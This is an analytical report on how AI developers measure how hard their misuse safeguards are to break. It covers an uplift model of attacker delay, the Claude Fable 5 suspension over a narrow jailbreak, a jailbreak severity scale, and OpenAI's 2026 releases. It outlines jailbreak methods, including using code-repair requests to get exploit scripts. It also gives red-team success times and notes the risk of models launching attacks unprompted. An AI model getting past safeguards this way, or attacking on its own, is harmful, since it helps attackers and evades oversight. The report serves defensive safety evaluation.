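An attacker needs time r/Q to make r requests without safeguards, and r/Q + E(r) with them. The safeguards delay the attacker by E(r) but don't change the chance of success after r requests.

The printed formula for R_none contains p_pre where p_none belongs. This is probably a slip, since Clymer and colleagues define p_none on the same page and no other equation uses it. Taken literally, the formula would compare the protected assistant with the unprotected one, and the uplift could never be positive.

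### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. An attacker needs answers to 90 requests and makes 3 a day, so an unprotected assistant would answer them all in 30 eight-hour working days. He succeeds if he doesn't give up first. He would have no chance without the assistant, so the baseline risk is zero. Attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 working days.

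The share of attackers who last 30 days is e^(−30/60), or about 61%. If the safeguards add E days, the share falls to e^(−(30 + E)/60). The safeguards therefore multiply the risk by e^(−E/60), whatever the values of a and D.

| Effort to get past the safeguards | Days added | Attackers who last long enough | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% | – |
| One 7-hour jailbreak that then works for every request | 0.9 | 59.8% | 1.4% |
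| The same jailbreak, found by a novice who needs 50 times as long | 43.8 | 29.3% | 52% |
| 7 hours of work for every request | 78.8 | 16.3% | 73% |

The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed seven hours to get past the safeguards of the better protected of the two models in its best-known comparison. If an attacker has to make that effort only once, it adds less than a day to a 30-day project, and hardly anyone gives up because of it.

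The third row depends entirely on the multiplier for novices, which nobody has measured. With a multiplier of 10 the reduction would be 14%, and with 100 it would be 77%. Clymer and colleagues count the red team's hours without a multiplier because they expect paid specialists to be faster than novices, which would make the estimate cautious. A developer that followed them could claim only a 1.4% reduction from its safeguards against the 7-hour jailbreak. It would be tempted to apply a multiplier, and its safety case would then depend on a guess. The multiplier also applies only to work that novices do themselves. Once somebody posts the jailbreak, novices can copy it, and the safeguards no longer provide the 52% reduction.

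The reduction also depends on how much attackers differ. If half of them need 7 hours and the other half need 693, the average is still 350 hours, as in the third row, but the reduction is only 39% instead of 52%. The fast half is barely slowed down, and the extra delay for the slow half doesn't make up for it. A developer that puts the red team's average time into the model will overstate its protection, so it needs the individual curves.

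### Search cost and cost per use

In the simplest case, the total evasion time is a search cost S, which the attacker pays once, plus a cost per use c for each request:

E(r) = S + cr.

If the jailbreak that took 7 hours to find also takes five minutes to use on each request, 90 requests take 7.5 hours, longer than the search. A developer that reports only the time to the first jailbreak may leave out the larger part of its protection. It may also leave out that the jailbreak works instantly on every request and the safeguards add no delay after it is found. Red teams should therefore report separately how long it takes to find a jailbreak and how long it takes to use it on each request.

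Anthropic's public demonstration allows a rough estimate of both. The winners spent an average of 50 hours on eight questions, and at least three hours on the last one. If an attacker needed only those 50 hours, the risk in the worked example would fall by 10%. If each of the other 82 requests took three more hours, the total would be 296 hours and the risk would fall by 46%. The three-hour figure comes from only four people. Practice might lower it, but a real attacker would also have to work without the automatic scorer.

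The definition of a universal jailbreak affects this calculation. Clymer and colleagues define it as a procedure that anyone can apply to any question with almost no effort and that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. The winning methods in Anthropic's demonstration would not qualify, because they needed hours of adjustment for new questions.

In 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks that, like the Frontier Model Forum's draft, scores ease of discovery and ease of use separately. A secret technique that took specialists months to find gets the lowest score for ease of discovery but can still score high for ease of use.

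### How a prerelease figure decays

The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if it estimates beforehand that the risk is below the threshold. While the assistant is in use, the developer keeps the red team working, sometimes for months on one search, and has testers look for jailbreaks that others have posted or put up for sale. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works.

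The second policy is necessary because far more people attack a system after release than before. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of collective work. If breaks occur at that constant rate, a prerelease team that works for 500 hours has a 13% chance of finding one. Against the same safeguards, ten thousand users who each try for an hour a month would find almost three a month. If one of them shares the method, everybody else needs almost no effort to find a jailbreak.

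A bounty programme pays people to spend some of those hours working for the developer. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its programme has averaged more than 100 active bounty hunters a month since May 2025, with a top payment of $45,000. If 100 hunters each spent ten hours a month and found jailbreaks at the same rate per hour, they would find about one universal jailbreak every four months.

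Repairs counteract the decay by making attackers repeatedly search for new jailbreaks. In the worked example, each jailbreak takes 7 hours to find. If the developer disables each one after a day, the attacker needs 30 of them, which take 210 hours to find, and the reduction in risk rises from 1.4% to 35%. If each jailbreak lasts ten working days, the attacker needs only three, and the reduction is 4%. Both the 35% and 4% figures assume that every new jailbreak is as hard to find as the first and that the developer notices each one.

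A jailbreak is hard to notice when the attacker keeps it to himself. By February 2026 Anthropic had given its searches of stored conversations less priority because it hadn't found them "actionable enough". Attackers who share nothing may therefore need to find a jailbreak only once.

### Three months of warning

To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure. Attempts start at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears and removes all protection. Attackers already at work keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant. With the example parameters, the annual risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within one month would have time to spare.

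Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month limit as arbitrary and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Anthropic set itself a similar limit in May 2025. If it learns of a change that could materially weaken its argument for the safeguards, it will investigate and take corrective action within 30 days, though it expects to finish many repairs sooner.

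The three months depend on the parameters. In the worked example with 7 hours of effort per request, if a universal jailbreak removes all of that effort, the annual risk doubles within 16 days and reaches 3.7 times its old level within 30. This assumes the calculation counts the requests attackers have already fulfilled. If the old level was just over half the threshold, a one-month response would come too late.

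The simulation's way of counting successes also makes the warning look longer. The published pseudo-code records a success on the day an attempt ends rather than the day the attacker gets the last answer he needs. In the worked example, a successful attacker would be willing to go on for another 60 days on average, so the simulation would record his success an average of 60 days late. If successes are counted on the day of the last answer, they become 3.6 times as frequent as soon as the jailbreak appears, because every attacker who is partway through speeds up at once. Attackers who are almost finished leave the developer very little time, however long a new attempt would take.

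### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model:

1. No attempt of less than two weeks succeeds.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
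6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

They concede that some of these are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk.

The fourth assumption is wrong in both directions. Safeguards can reduce the number of attempts by frightening people off, since a developer may report them to the police. A capable assistant might also encourage people who would never have tried, or help them do more damage, which would raise a or D. The quality of the answers also matters. In Anthropic's experiment, the novices with a ready-made jailbreak spent almost no time on evasion, yet did no better than the group with only the internet. A model that counts only time would have treated their assistant as unprotected. The red team's scores from 0 to 1 are meant to prevent this error, but they work only if the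 scorer notices what a degraded answer lacks.

The fifth assumption is unrealistic when a question is easier to answer elsewhere. Suppose an attacker in the worked example could succeed in 120 days without any assistant. The unprotected assistant then raises his chance of success from 14% to 61%. If each request takes 7 hours of evasion, he needs 109 days and his chance is 16%, so the safeguards have removed 94% of the uplift. At 10 hours per request he would need about 143 days, and the formula gives a negative uplift because it assumes he keeps using the assistant even when working without it is faster. A real attacker would stop using it, so p_post should never be lower than p_none. He would also use the assistant for easy requests and other sources for the rest, which the model leaves out.

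Fast harm is a more serious problem. Suppose a public universal jailbreak works on every tenth day, in line with Anthropic's 2025 forecast, and attackers rely on it. An attacker who needs 90 answers but can use only three a day needs 30 such days, spread over roughly 300, and the risk falls by about 99%. An attacker who can collect all 90 answers in one day and use them later waits about four and a half days on average, and the risk falls by only 7%. The two cases differ only in the sixth assumption.

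Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In February 2026 Anthropic still had no confident view, though it expected that people with months to spend would gain far more from continuing advice. Clymer and colleagues leave fast threats an open question because the developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time, so their method is a poor fit for any attack that needs only a handful of answers.

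The developer also has to ask experts to estimate the number of attempts, the damage per success and the attackers' patience. Suppose experts expect two attempts a year and $10 billion of damage from each success. With the safeguards in the third row of the table, the expected damage is about $5.9 billion a year, and a developer with a threshold of $1 billion could not release the assistant. If the experts instead expect one attempt every five years, the same red-team results give an expected damage of $0.59 billion a year, and the developer could release it.

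Comparisons between two sets of safeguards are more reliable because a and D cancel out, but they still depend on how patient attackers are. If the mean patience is 20 days instead of 60, the 52% reduction in the table becomes 89%, and if it is 180 days, the reduction becomes 22%. A developer can try a range of values and check whether one version of the safeguards is better across the whole range.

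Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise caution wherever the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details. They also warn that choosing conservative values everywhere risks "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies. For example, if experts make the number of attempts, the damage and the probability of success each three times too high, the estimated risk is 27 times too high. The defence of uncertain models is convincing when a developer wants to know which safeguard to improve or what to measure next. It is weaker when a decision depends on whether the estimate is below a threshold, because a reasonable change in one guess can reverse the decision.

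### Use by developers

No developer appears to have published a release decision based on a model of this kind. Anthropic has come closest to publishing what such a model needs, but its February 2026 report is as qualitative as its argument for releasing Claude Opus 4. In the report, Anthropic describes its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

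Anthropic is uncertain what its models could do for an attacker because it does not know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree on how much practical experience a weapon requires, and its tests use harmless substitutes for the real tasks. These reasons correspond closely to the inputs that Clymer's uplift model needs, and all three make p_pre(t) hard to estimate.

Anthropic's practice resembles the second and third policies. The company has a permanent bounty programme, makes rapid repairs, and generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers. However, it has not published a number that would trigger a restriction.

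Outsiders could judge such arguments more easily if developers reported their evidence in the same way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. With both measurements, readers could add their own guesses about attackers. The AI Security Institute sees value in developers showing their full justification to outside reviewers, and possibly publishing a redacted version.

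The GovAI report also calls for separate results for each major form of access, because the same model may come with different safeguards. Anthropic lets one large life sciences company exempt up to 10,000 users from its classifiers. A few hundred other users are also exempt, not counting users of its product for classified government networks. A red-team curve from the public version doesn't apply to these users because they have no classifiers to get past. Protection against misuse in their case depends mainly on how carefully Anthropic and its customers choose and supervise them.

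## Claude Fable 5: released, withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Red teams had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours, by the company's count, without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model because of a report of a much narrower jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone until 1 July. The dispute was about what the narrow jailbreak let an attacker do, which red-team hours do not measure, and nobody claimed that it had been hard to find.

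### One model in two versions

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day without the cyber safeguards. Only vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software, could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials when given known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, did so in 8.8%. The safeguards on Fable 5 had to prevent the public from using this extra capability.

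A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This is true only when the classifiers catch the request. In an exploit-writing test without any jailbreak, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average.

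Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It called robustness testing essential to establishing that Fable 5 was safe enough for general release, but did not say that it would have held the model back if experts had broken the safeguards in one day.

### The tests before launch

Most testers worked on a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would be due to the safeguards and not to the model's lack of ability.

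| Testers | System attacked | Published effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single questions, later some multi-step tasks, but not reliably |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | 100,000 attempts, about 1,000 hours | two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | none |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days adapting one attack, about five on another | a Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
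| 10a Labs | not specified | about 20 hours | none |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | not published | none |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The published times add up to roughly 1,100 hours, counting each day of testing as eight hours of work by one person. The rest of the "thousands of hours" must come from work whose length Anthropic did not publish, such as its internal testing and the US government's. Testers also spent nearly all of the published hours on Opus 4.8, with safeguards that Anthropic considered similar but not identical.

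The public bounty is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Anthropic's 2025 demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the new safeguards had been as easy to break as the old ones, a 1,000-hour bounty would have produced no universal jailbreak 76% of the time. Participants also faced restrictions that real attackers might not. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

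The UK AI Security Institute combined manual and automated methods and got further in a few days than the bounty's participants did in 1,000 hours. On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads its red team, described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The institute warned against using its times to measure Fable 5's relative robustness, because it had tested in a hurry and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. The team might be faster next time because it has already done some of that adaptation.

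Anthropic disclosed at launch that narrow jailbreaks existed, that one of them had produced a Firefox exploit, and that British experts were making progress on a broader jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had also told the government about the planned release several times and that the government did not object.

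### The Amazon report

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning, Axios reported. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all users.

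Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Willison (2026) quotes her description of the experiment. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the patches, working by hand in several steps. According to Fortune (2026), Moussouris found the bypass easy but thought that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

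Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, said that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

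Anthropic ran those retests itself, but many security experts agreed with its conclusion. Dozens of practitioners called the controls misguided and saw no unique hacking ability in the reported jailbreaks, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. SC Media reported that more than 100 security leaders signed an open letter against the block. The software vendor Codenotary defended the suspension, mainly by citing what a model of this class might be able to do, but acknowledged that the details of the jailbreak were in dispute.

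Anthropic's retests show that what the researchers obtained was harmless, but leave open whether the technique could obtain something worse. The researchers had used known or planted flaws that weaker models could also find. On such flaws, a technique that unlocks the full abilities of Mythos 5 may look the same as one that unlocks very little.

A harder test, such as trying the technique on five different Firefox flaws from Anthropic's evaluation, could have quickly distinguished the two possibilities. Assuming independent trials, all five attempts would fail about once in 50,000 times with the full abilities of Mythos 5, compared with 63% of the time with those of Opus 4.8. Neither Anthropic's statement nor its account of the redeployment includes such a test.

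### The government's reasons

Just Security pointed out that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on technologies essential to national security. The other is an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground depends on whether a jailbreak is universal. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the second ground in the models' reported offensive abilities, but called a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

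The Commerce Department's fullest explanation on the record came from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau. He told a congressional hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. S&P Global's report of the hearing contains no findings from CAISI. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision.

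Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported unnamed officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That would be far more serious than what Anthropic and Moussouris described, but the article gives no evidence for it. The two sides may also have been judging different evidence, because Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

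Officials also objected to Anthropic's reaction. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details. If the officials' account is right, the decision depended partly on whether they trusted Anthropic to respond well to a jailbreak, which hours of testing before launch do not measure.

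The government seems to have given more weight to a model's capability than to the effort needed to get past its safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The think-tank analysis *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026) notes that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. The government did not impose export controls on GPT-5.5, but imposed them for the first time over a narrow jailbreak of a stronger model.

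The order in which the models returned supports the same conclusion. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, although it lacks the cyber safeguards. Fable 5, which has them, did not return until 30 June. For the selected partners, the government relied on knowing who the users were.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models when he withdrew the remaining controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that his letter linked the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for that judgement.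 If CAISI did hold this view of the old safeguards, their strength alone cannot explain why the government kept the model offline.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks as grounds for a decision

Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt all new frontier releases. The first part of the argument is sound, because every safeguard in use has narrow jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that a scientist at the US standards agency NIST has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. The proof shows that a jailbreak always exists, but not how long it takes to find. If the existence of a jailbreak were enough to justify a ban, a government would have to ban every model. The second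 part of the argument is overstated, because officials said they were applying the standard only to models at the level of Mythos or above.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is a weaker argument for release in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic had focused on universal jailbreaks in 2025 because a novice building a biological weapon would need dozens of answers. A hacker who already has the other skills may need only one answer, such as a description of an unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use. The relevant measure of effort for that attacker is how long it takes to find the first narrow jailbreak that yields something new and serious.

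Bounty participants found two narrow jailbreaks in about a thousand hours, which gives a rough rate of one per 500 hours for narrow jailbreaks in general. Both were on the simpler tasks, so harder ones would presumably take longer. This rate can be consistent with a bypass as simple as asking the model to fix some code, because the two concern different kinds of output. The bounty required participants to complete an offensive task and would have paid nothing for repairs to flawed code.

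Anthropic applied a similar distinction to another claimed jailbreak in launch week. A company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Coaxing the model to continue after it has refused does not meet that definition. The definition is reasonable for measuring danger, but somebody has to judge how harmful an output is before the hours can count, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that judgement in June.

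It would have been useful to know how long a red team, starting from Amazon's technique, would have needed to obtain something that Opus 4.8 could not produce. Success within an afternoon would have supported the government's alarm, while several weeks without success would have supported Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as narrow. Officials would still have had to decide how many hours were enough for a model with these abilities, and neither side had published a threshold in advance.

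CNAS recommends a permanent process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate its severity and match the response to the rating. The rating would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it works in single answers or in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the output is, and how many people could obtain the technique. On the first two criteria, the UK institute's unfinished attack would probably rate higher than Amazon's. The government acted after Amazon's report, though the institute's results had been public since launch day.

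### The price of a wider classifier margin

Fable 5 already had a much larger classifier margin than any earlier Claude model, and users had complained that it blocked too much. Anthropic judged that the Amazon technique fell within this margin. A jailbreak within the margin gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm.

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what the classifiers should block. It classed fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can find as low-risk, and finding those that no other widely available model can find as high-risk. The classifiers still block a large fraction of low-risk requests as part of the safety margin. These distinctions are hard to enforce because a request to fix code looks the same whether the flaw is trivial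 or previously unknown. A classifier that checks the model's answer has to judge how difficult the flaw was to find. Blocking more ordinary requests avoids this problem but makes the model less useful to programmers.

In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It wrote that the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic claimed only that CAISI had tested the safeguards and found them strong. The figure applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic did not publish how long a red team would need to find a variation that works, so the effect of the wider safety margin on attack effort is unknown.

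However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more. Even a small increase can affect many people because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 receives ten million coding requests a day and that 100 of them use the reported technique. If the new classifier wrongly flags one additional request in a thousand, it interrupts 10,000 more harmless requests a day to stop about 100 that use the technique.

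Opus 4.8 answers most flagged requests, so users usually get a weaker model instead of a refusal. This is less disruptive for users, but it also reduces the security benefit. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report, so blocking the technique may send the request to a model that can do the same work. The new classifier improves security mainly if the technique could have reached abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, but Anthropic denied that it could.

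### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the episode that developers and governments need a common way to rate how severe a jailbreak is. It began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
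| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | other available tools can do the same | expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | how many targets or tasks it works on | a single vulnerability | many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | skilled prompting and many retries | works on the first or second try |
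| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | months of specialist work, or known only to a trusted reporter | already public |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one before. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

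The scale's last two axes measure attack effort, separating the work of finding a jailbreak from the work of using it, much as the smartcard scheme does. Red-team hours mostly affect the discoverability rating, which distinguishes between techniques that are public, those that "standard red-team effort" can find and those that need specialist work, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The more hours a jailbreak took to find, the less severe its rating. The scale doesn't count hours in which nobody found anything, because it rates individual jailbreaks and not the safeguards as a whole. A developer therefore can't use it before release to state how well a model would resist attack.

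Effort also counts only if there is some capability gain, so a jailbreak that scores zero on that axis is rated CJS-0, however easy the technique is. The jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably get that rating on Anthropic's account. The officials who believed it had opened the model's full abilities would have rated it at or near the top, as broad, easy to use and highly capable. Using the scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but they would have needed further tests to find out who was right.

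Assessors may raise the computed level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. This rule prevents a developer from arguing a high rating down afterwards, though it offers less protection if the developer also scores capability gain, since a zero there ends the assessment. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise the level include a jailbreak that has no quick fix, one that becomes more dangerous when combined with others, and a narrow or unreliable technique that reveals a critical unknown flaw in widely used software. The last example supports the view that a narrow jailbreak can sometimes justify a strong response.

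Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. The same finding today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to rate an output, although it requires a date on every rating. It is riskier for rating a technique, because a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell might later find an unknown flaw, and an assessor who had tried it only on known flaws would score its capability gain as zero. Anthropic's retests of the Amazon technique have the same weakness. Assessors could fix this by trying each reported jailbreak on tasks that only the strongest models can do.

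### Criticism and adoption

The CJS scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber welcomes the idea but warns that CVSS became a poor guide to action when organisations relied on it alone. CVSS rates severity without considering whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does, and the US cybersecurity agency has replaced it as the basis for federal repair deadlines. Similarly, none of the CJS scale's four axes covers what the model is connected to, although the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

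Resilient Cyber also questions whether companies should own the scale used to assess their own models, and suggests an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. OWASP was already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The critic is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes an earlier scoring system for jailbreaks. If each group keeps its own scale, a developer could call a jailbreak "low" while a government calls it "high", leaving them no closer to agreement than in June 2026.

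For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports and a new bounty programme for Fable 5. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of the model, and FAR.AI found none in July using a fixed set of attacks.

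In late November, Anthropic still described the scale as an early draft. The Frontier Model Forum's very similar scheme was still a draft in December. Resilient Cyber's objection about ownership applies to that scheme too, because AI developers founded the forum.

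## OpenAI's staged releases from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released three flagship models with growing cyber abilities in 2026: GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for the first two, some within hours, but neither finding prevented a release. With Astra, OpenAI relied more on controlling who could use the strongest cyber abilities. It did not publish a minimum amount of attack effort that the safeguards had to withstand for any of the three models. By September it also had to guard against attacks that its models started without being asked, a risk that attack effort does not measure.

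### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs. The company first published it in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model as High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. A model is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

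In cybersecurity, either of two abilities makes a model Critical:

- finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and building working exploits for them, without human intervention
- planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a rating of High. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

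Before it releases a model at either level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, when only its own staff use the model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards for a Critical cyber model must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems or attacking hardened targets, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

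In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced that the model was Critical. Part of the evidence came from a test in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours on a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its attacks succeeded on fully hardened targets.

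OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for some capabilities but not for how hard its safeguards must be to break. For example, a score of 31% on a virology test, roughly what the top fifth of experts achieve, is one of four indicative thresholds for High capability in biology. OpenAI's staff describe the safeguards in a confidential report, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

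### Red-team results

| Model | Outside testers | Published effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | about 6 hours | one, for cyber misuse |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AI Security Institute | "hours" for some jailbreaks | at least one in every round, for cyber misuse |
| GPT-6 Astra | four private organisations | not published | none that met OpenAI's criteria |

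Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI did not withdraw the model, and it opened a bounty programme in which selected researchers could submit universal jailbreaks, according to the blogger thezvi's *GPT 5.5*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and set the cyber safeguards to block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. Because the stricter blocking also affected harmless users, OpenAI let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

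The UK institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, according to the security vendor Penligent. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as exploit development and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks the institute reported, then released the model. The institute expected further red-teaming to uncover similar methods.

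The testers broke the safeguards in every round, including the last. OpenAI says it retests after each fix, so it probably confirmed that the reported attacks no longer worked, but not that the same experts would fail against the repaired system. FAR.AI's predetermined attacks produced no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that July, which suggests that only adaptive attackers would find the remaining weaknesses.

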